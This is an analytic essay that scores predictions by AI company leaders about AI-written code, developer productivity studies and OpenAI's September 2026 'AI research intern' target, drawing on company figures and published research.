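Greenblatt took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median was about four and a half months, and that he gave the event about a 65% chance of happening within six. That left 35% for what actually happened. Suppose a rival had given the prediction only a 20% chance, and so 80% to its failure. The rival's advantage would be

log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

This is close to Redwood Research's estimate of a little over one bit, which Greenblatt made by imagining his whole forecast compared with Amodei's, rather than only a yes-or-no outcome at month six. The rival couldn't have gained much more by being bolder, because even someone certain that Amodei would be wrong would have gained only 1.5 bits.

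The small penalty depends on the generous assumption that Amodei was only 65% sure. Someone who says "three to six months" may mean they are 90% sure it will happen in that range. If the other 10% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, they are 95% sure it will happen by month six, and the rival's advantage grows to 4 bits.

Scoring at month six also treats a rival who expected a one-year delay the same as one who expected a delay of decades. Suppose Amodei had given 65% to the first six months, 25% to the following year and 10% to any later date, and a skeptic had given those periods 20%, 10% and 70%. The skeptic is 1.2 bits ahead in September 2025. But once the share passes 90% during the following year, Amodei is 1.3 bits ahead for the whole forecast, because he gave that year 25% and the skeptic 10%. A rival who had given that year 60% would have scored higher than both.

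### What all the extra code was worth

Greenblatt had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate the gain for researchers, and got a higher figure. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so producing 8 times as much code doesn't mean producing 8 times as much research. Kwa began with a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, in which, if nothing else about the job speeds up,

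gain in research output = (gain in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa tested a range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking of experiments, and the gain stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. This stability is partly a mathematical coincidence that occurs when output has grown about 7.4 times, so the gain would vary more with these assumptions for a 45-fold increase.

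The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also ask AI for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. He estimated a gain of about 2.5 times.

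Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought Kwa was relying too much on one metric. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Putting 2.5 into Kwa's formula gives a gain of only 1.6. That would fit Greenblatt's guess, and Anthropic has published nothing that rules it out.

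Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with its newest model as they would without AI, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Many of its staff also thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. A line of Claude's code was therefore probably less valuable than a line written by a person when Amodei called his prediction true.

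The 45-fold figure needs even more caution. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. AI progress also depends on computing power, so there is no reason to expect progress to keep pace with the volume of code.

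### The prediction for January 2027

In January 2026, Amodei went further and said that AI might be doing most or all of software engineering, end to end, in six to twelve months. His March 2025 prediction had left specification and design to programmers. "End to end" also includes working out how to solve a problem, testing the solution and getting it into use.

The prediction doesn't specify how much of the work AI must do, since "most" could mean anything from 51% up and "all" means 100%, and he didn't limit the claim to Anthropic. It is also unclear where the job begins. *When AI builds itself* describes three levels of responsibility for an engineer. A beginner gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the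 team should build next quarter. The prediction is much easier to meet if "end to end" starts after someone has set the goal than if it includes setting the goal.

Claude had made fast progress at the middle level by May 2026. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty and counts one as a success if Claude clearly completes the user's task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation, and Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

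These figures support the prediction but aren't enough to confirm it. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and it may count some failures as successes. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, so the 76% excludes the work they do themselves. A session usually covers only one part of a project, and someone still has to combine the parts.

Anthropic also reported that Claude was still far behind skilled people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. People still reviewed code, and their review had become a bottleneck. The company had added an automatic reviewer and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

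The predicted range of six to twelve months runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so the prediction is still open. It may well have come true already if it only has to hold for most of the engineering at Anthropic after people have set the goals, but it will almost certainly fail if it means all software engineering everywhere. To judge the interpretations in between, Anthropic would need to publish the fraction of its engineering projects that Claude takes from a stated goal to working software without an engineer stepping in, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure, even when it is above 90%.

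## AI-written code across the industry, and its effect on output

Anthropic sells the coding agent that its own engineers use, so the share of its code written by AI isn't a good guide to other companies. Google and Microsoft have published figures too, and researchers have estimated AI's share of code on GitHub without relying on company claims.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has given several updates on how much of the company's new code is AI-generated. The share was more than a quarter in October 2024, as McKenna (2024) reported in *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*, and around 30% in April 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 50% for fall 2025 and 75% for April 2026. By then the wording had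 changed to "AI-generated and approved by engineers".

It isn't clear how Google calculated these percentages. Pichai's 30% is close to what Google's character-counting formula gave for March 2025 with pasted text included. By April 2026, however, he was describing the workflow as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents. Google may have changed its method between the two figures, which would explain part of the rise from 30% to 75%.

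Microsoft's figure is vaguer than Google's. At LlamaCon in April 2025, Satya Nadella said that "maybe 20 to 30 percent of the code that is inside of our repos" in some projects was "probably all written by software", according to PC Gamer. Taken literally, this is a share of all existing code, whereas Google counts only new code. On that reading, a project with 10 million lines from before AI would need to add 4.3 million AI-written lines to reach 30%. But Nadella may well have meant new code.

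Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a newer number. The Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* still gave "up to 30%" in May 2026, and wrongly dated Nadella's remark to that year. The article reported that Microsoft was canceling most Claude Code licenses in the division that makes Windows and moving the engineers to GitHub Copilot. Engineers there already had agents, so AI was probably writing well over 30% of Microsoft's new code by then.

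### An independent estimate from Python code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job). This let them estimate AI's share of code from the code itself, without company logs or marks left by agents. *Science* published a revised version of the paper as Daniotti et al. (2026).

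The classifier learned from examples of human-written and AI-written code. Most of the human examples were functions from 2018, before capable language models existed. For each one, a language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Using two models made the AI version less likely to copy the original. Because the two functions in each pair did much the same job, the classifier had to learn how AI writes code rather than what people ask it to write. In tests on new examples, it scored a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 96% of the time.

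The researchers then ran it on 5 million functions from open-source GitHub projects, dating from 2019 through 2024. The functions came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and samples of 2,000 developers a year from each of five other countries.

AI's share of code in the United States rose from roughly zero in 2020 to 29% at the end of 2024, with jumps after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For December 2024, the 2025 version gives 24% for Germany, 23% for France, 22% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. India started late but caught up quickly from 2023. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

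These estimates cover only open-source Python code. The figure for China may be distorted because many Chinese programmers use another site, Gitee. The classifier is also somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* rounds the American figure up to "around one-third" of all new functions in the country, without limiting it to Python.

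Daniotti et al. note that their 29% is close to the figures Microsoft and Amazon have given for their own code, and take this as a sign that it may hold beyond open source. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company's figure depends so much on how it counts AI-written code. But the estimate makes it very unlikely that AI was writing most of the world's code three months later, when Amodei made his prediction.

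### Agents on GitHub in 2026

Nobody has published a similar estimate for 2026, so the newer evidence comes from traces that agents leave in projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for instruction files for agents and for agents named as authors. In April 2026, they found such traces in 72% to 76% of projects started since the previous August and in 26% to 33% of older ones. An earlier count, *Agentic Much?* (2026), found them in 22% to 29% of established projects.

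A trace shows only that someone used an agent, possibly just once. Among the new projects with agent files, 42% had visible AI help in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 20% of older projects. The new projects aren't typical software, since many are themselves tools for AI agents.

Counting individual changes gives much lower numbers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* followed a set of projects over time and found that the share of commits with visible signs of AI use rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. Amplifying (2026) checked the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub around 1 December and found signs of an agent in 17.8%.

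GitHub's own figure for September, just over 40%, is more than twice as high. It almost certainly includes private projects, which outside researchers can't see. Those projects hold about 82% of the source code on the site, according to heise online's *GitHub*.

Even GitHub's figure probably misses a lot of AI-written code. According to EconoTimes's report on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Agents' shares of 17% in March and 40% in September imply that pull requests without an agent's first draft rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Programmers can't have nearly doubled their hand-typed work in six months, so many of those extra pull requests must contain AI-written code that a person submitted, or come from agents that GitHub didn't recognize.

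### What this means for predictions about "all code"

| Date | What was counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New code at Google | Over 25% |
| December 2024 | New open-source Python functions, United States | 29% |
| April 2025 | Code in some Microsoft projects | 20–30% |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% |
| September 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub that an agent started | Over 40% |
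| December 2026 | Recent public pull requests with an agent's mark | 18% |

None of these figures is a share of all code, which nobody has measured. Total activity on GitHub gives a rough upper limit. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion a month. If people still made as many commits by hand as a year earlier, those would be 17% of the total, and AI and other automation would account for the other 83%. Some agents commit very often, which inflates the count, so AI's true share of code is probably lower. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that AI writes between 40% and 80% of new code on GitHub. A prediction of "most code" could therefore be right or wrong today depending on the measure, while a prediction of 90% of all code still looks wrong.

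Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within about five years. He said this on the 20VC podcast episode *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World*, released on 31 March 2025. TechSpot puts the date at 2030 and quotes his caveat that "authorship is still going to be human". Amodei's prediction, made the same month, was for a slightly lower share in roughly a tenth of the time.

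Scott's prediction is still open, and it has a good chance of coming true. The odds that an agent started a given pull request were about 1 to 5 in March 2026 and 2 to 3 in September, so they more than tripled in six months. If they kept growing at that rate, agents' share of pull requests would reach 95% around early 2028. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the last adopters may be slow, particularly companies with old code or strict security rules. But Scott could be right even if programmers kept typing as much code as before, because AI's share would reach 95% once the total amount of code was 20 times what they typed.

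### How much time a high share can save

The same reasoning shows why a high share needn't mean a large gain in output. Let *c* be the fraction of a programmer's working time that used to go into writing code, and *s* the share of that coding that AI now does at no cost in time. The rest of the job takes as long as before, so

new time = (1 − c) + c(1 − s) = 1 − cs

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − cs)

If coding was 30% of the job and AI does 90% of it, the work takes 73% as long as before, which is a speed-up of about 1.4. The result depends much more on *c* than on whether AI writes 90% or all of the code:

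| Coding as a fraction of the job | AI does 90% of coding | AI does all coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (Amazon's "one hour per day") | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that using AI takes no time. Programmers have to explain what they want, wait for it and check the result. In the example with *c* = 0.3, AI saves 27% of the original working time. If these steps take longer than that, the programmer is slower than before.

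A published share is also a poor estimate of *s*, because it includes code that nobody would have written without AI. At the invented firm Larkfield, AI's share was 67%, but AI had replaced only a quarter of the typing that engineers used to do. With *c* = 0.3, the speed-up on the old work is 1.08, whereas using 67% for *s* would give 1.25. The extra lines that AI wrote may also have value, which the formula doesn't count.

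The formula is too pessimistic in another way, because AI can also help with the parts of the job other than writing code. An agent that finds the cause of a crash or reviews a colleague's change saves time that the formula treats as fixed.

Daniotti et al. measured a much smaller effect than most values in the table. They compared the same developers at different times and found that an increase in AI's share of their code from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers gained 6.2%, while beginners, who used AI more, showed no significant gain. The researchers think that errors in measuring each person's AI use make these figures too low.

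### METR's two attempts to measure the speed-up

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI affected the time developers took to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

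The result surprised the researchers too, Fortune reported. It is too weak to prove that AI coding tools don't work, though people have quoted it as proof ever since. With so few developers, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, as Dubach notes, and the trial tested early-2025 tools on people who had little to gain from help with their own code. The trial is better evidence that surveys of how much time AI saves developers are unreliable, since developers can be wrong even about whether it makes them faster or slower.

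METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, according to O'Reilly. For example, if a developer has ten equal tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, it saves her 25% overall. But if she keeps the first five out of the trial because doing them by hand would be miserable, METR measures no saving.

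METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, so a trial of this kind may no longer be possible.

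### A company that doubled its pull requests

Researchers can instead follow developers as they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

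The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The order itself had little effect, and the company needed ten months to get near its target. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use.

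AI accounts for only part of the doubling. When He et al. compared each adopter with coworkers in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave even smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The simple formula would give the same 1.46-fold increase if AI did 90% of the coding and coding had been 35% of the job.

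The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split one change into several, even though a target like this gives them a reason to. They also shipped more features and bug fixes, and working extra days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, didn't rise either, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. This is reassuring but limited evidence about quality, because developers don't revert code that is merely hard to maintain, and the study included no data on outages.

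The company met its target partly by having people check less of the code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

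### From commits to releases

Merging a pull request is not the same as releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from their first use of an AI tool to the software they released. It compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately.

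They found that the gain shrinks at almost every stage:

| Increase after adopting | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

Together, autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. People often start using a tool when they are about to be busy, which could exaggerate the effect on commits. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of only 23%.

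To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of six stages, from lines through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, and more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, if one stage produces *A* times as much as before, the next produces

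(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. If *A* is 2, the next stage rises by a factor of 1.43. Even if *A* were infinite, it would rise by a factor of only 1.59. Applying the formula five times, from lines to releases, shows that an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by about 9%. The researchers call the model highly stylized, but it makes the same point as the simpler formula, that there is a ceiling on what faster typing can achieve.

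Agents did better than this model predicts, because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

The effect on software use is weaker still. Before agents, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store each month; in April 2026, about 100,000 did. But each month's new apps together didn't get more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet. The data can't separate these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

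### Why the results don't contradict each other

These studies' findings range from AI slowing programmers down by a fifth to nearly tripling their output, and much of the difference comes from what they measure. For example, a programmer might have spent a 40-hour week on each release, with 12 hours of coding and 28 hours of other work. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, the coding takes 1.2 hours and the release takes 29.2. If she also spends four hours a week on extras she would never have written by hand, such as a dashboard for her own use, those four hours produce as much code as 40 hours of coding used to.

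In the remaining 36 hours she completes 1.23 releases. She produces about 4.6 times as much code as before and 23% more releases, and AI writes 90% of her code. Someone could use accurate figures to describe her as either almost five times as productive or barely changed. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, which can be true of particular tasks without being true of a whole project.

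The rest of the difference comes from when people did the work and what kind of code they worked on. METR's first trial used the tools of early 2025, while the company that He and colleagues studied saw its largest gains a year later, with much better models. At that company, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and METR's developers were working on established projects they already knew.

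The limit on output also changes as the tools improve. Autocomplete helped only with typing, but agents now open pull requests and other AI systems review them. If AI did enough of the testing and review, releases could start to rise almost as fast as commits, even if the share of code written by AI stayed the same.

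## AI research assistants: OpenAI's September 2026 target and other milestones

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced two goals for AI that could help with more of AI research than writing code (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. It aimed to have a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

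Both men on stage warned that this might not happen. Pachocki said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called the September date "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." He repeated the warning in a written summary: "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

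"Plausible" could mean a probability from about 30% to 70%. If a scorer takes it as 50%, Altman loses one bit whatever happens, so he was risking much less than Amodei had with his 90% prediction. But OpenAI had named a month and a product, which most of the insiders had not done.

### What counted as an intern

Nobody defined "intern" in the livestream, but in March 2026 MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) quoted Pachocki as wanting a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days".

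A podcast host also asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know it had reached the target, in an interview that appears in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Pachocki said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be, but he didn't name a test. He expected a system that year that could carry out a particular technical idea or run an evaluation in a different way, but not one that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment" (the problem of getting AI to do what people intend).

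On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* said that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, "including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Not stated | A few days for "a person" | Up to a few days for "a skilled researcher" |
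| Instructions | Not stated | A specific idea | A well-defined task, with people directing |
| Effect on research | Must "meaningfully accelerate" it | Not stated | Not in the definition |
| Required success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI therefore settled the main part of its definition five months after announcing the target and about six months before the deadline. It didn't shorten the tasks afterwards. If anything, "a skilled researcher" is a slightly higher standard than "a person", because a skilled researcher gets more done in a few days.

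The definition got easier in two other ways. Because of the word "including", a system could spend nearly all its time on one-hour jobs and still qualify by sometimes finishing a three-day one. The intern also no longer has to speed up research. OpenAI does say that its agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it presents this as an impression that many of its staff share and that its data are consistent with.

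If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the target was close to a simple extrapolation. Pachocki said in the livestream that the models of the time could do tasks that took people about five hours, so task length had to grow almost fivefold, to 24 hours, in 11 months. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before that. Over 11 months, five hours would grow to about 15 at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one. To meet the target, OpenAI needed the trend to speed up, which it did, and to hold for research as well as programming.

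### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

According to the announcement's most widely quoted figure, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday by mid-August. The ratio had been below one before June.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure counts the hours agents spent running, whatever they produced. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) calculates it as 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the hours of any agents started by other agents. Four agents running for a little over six hours each would reach that total, even if all four were stuck on the same error.

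Use also varied widely between people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some were using up to $23,000 a day by November. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $150,000. Use on that scale suggests the assistants are useful, but it is weaker evidence than a customer's spending would be, because the researchers aren't paying. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

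Some of the other data relate more closely to the work an intern would do. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them. If agents are answering those questions, they have taken over some work that colleagues used to do.

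OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Every type had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. That fits the description of an intern, who wouldn't normally decide what the laboratory studies.

None of these figures shows whether an agent can do a task that takes a researcher several days. Gear Live (2026) similarly criticized the evidence the day after the announcement as "mostly about spending and volume". It also pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

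### How often the agents succeeded

The most relevant evidence is how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. OpenAI had an AI system read the records of its agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates, which exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks.

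However, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published more data on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates for tasks completed without human help:

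| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But in October, after the deadline, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that fit into one working day. Success also depended heavily on the type of task, with an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

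The definition depends on tasks of a few days, but OpenAI's written announcement gives no success rate for them. The longest tasks that it and EconoTimes cover take four to eight hours. In October, doubling the task length cut the success rate by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. If longer tasks follow the same pattern, two more doublings would bring the rate to roughly 20% for tasks of two to four working days. With human help, it could easily be more than twice that.

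This estimate may be wrong in either direction. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and may hand over multi-day ones only when they expect it to manage them. The AI judge may also miss errors that a researcher would find a week later.

### Whether OpenAI met its target

There is good evidence that agents can do some research tasks that used to take days. Pachocki said in March that AI could finish experiments over a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He had been hard to convince, and a year earlier he hadn't even used autocomplete. Anthropic's Claude did similar work when it fixed the crashing training jobs in two hours instead of two to three days.

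OpenAI met its target on time under a charitable reading, which requires only a system that can complete some tasks lasting a few days while people direct it.

Read literally, the target was a system that OpenAI's researchers could use as they use an intern, giving it a project for the week and usually getting back something worth having. The human interventions don't rule this out, because interns need help too, and a good supervisor might talk to one every day. But scoring this reading requires knowing how often the agents succeed at multi-day tasks with that much help, and how often human interns do. OpenAI's written account includes neither number, so this reading can't be scored.

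In July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's new model, GPT-5.6, over a human research intern for most tasks. That suggests OpenAI may have met its target two months early, but it is one person's opinion of his own company's product. Constantin (2026) reports that Altman told developers on 29 September, "We now have an AI research intern".

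OpenAI graded its own target and had reason to be generous, so this success is weak evidence that its predictions are well calibrated. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had chosen a set of three-day tasks in March, stated the success rate it was aiming for, and let an outside group judge the results in September.

### Anthropic's 26%

In a comparable estimate published the same month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% about half a year earlier, and "collaborates" on more than 90%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

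These words come from a rating scale by the research group Epoch AI. The group's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its tasks are too broad to show much about AI research. One is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

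Epoch AI's own list has more than 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analyzing results, and communicating. Each category has smaller divisions, such as monitoring runs, which includes noticing that a training run is going wrong and getting it back on track. OpenAI used the same list to sort its agents' work. Epoch AI rates AI's part in each task from 0 to 5:

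| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0: Not used | None |
| 1: Marginal | Occasionally handy, but the work is done as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
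| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

OpenAI's intern falls between 3 and 4. It completes whole tasks if they are well defined, but people often step in. If Anthropic's estimate is right, Claude was doing the work of a fairly independent intern on about a quarter of the company's research and development.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", even though its own researchers made them and had no product to sell. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. A model might overrate the work of another copy of itself, or miss how much a researcher did away from the computer. A small change in where the raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" could move many tasks from one category to the other.

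The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a laboratory has ten tasks and AI leads three of them, which take up 10% of the staff's time. AI's share is 30% if every task counts equally and 10% if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because people spend less time on whatever AI has taken over.

Even so, small differences in judgment alone can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. The rise also matches OpenAI's data in direction and rough timing.

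Anthropic has other measurements that don't depend on a rating scale. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so its size wouldn't carry over to real training runs, but the results show that Claude had become very good at a research task with a clear goal.

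Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

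The researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favors the model. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models had the better idea only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one such moment in ten, a model with these scores would have the better idea about 24% of the time overall. Researchers would still gain from hearing its suggestions, but they shouldn't let it make the decisions.

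### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and DeepMind's internal index of its models' abilities was rising at a steady rate.

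Google's 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 26%. When Claude "leads" a task, a person still supervises and corrects it, so under Google's rule it might well count as a task that needed a person. Only the top rating on Epoch AI's scale clearly corresponds to the other 12%. Anthropic's figure also measures who does the work, while Google's index measures how quickly the models improve.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, sounded much less cautious at the end of November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. His claim could be true even if progress hadn't sped up, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace.

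Google DeepMind had given a different explanation in October, crediting its newest model's unusually good score to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer information, but no published measurement supports the November remark, so the October report is better evidence.

### Novel insights in 2026

In his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This differs from the intern target, since an intern can be useful without having any ideas of its own.

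This prediction came true on time. The clearest example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Patel (2026) discussed it with Brown in *Noam Brown* as part of an "explosion of maths progress".

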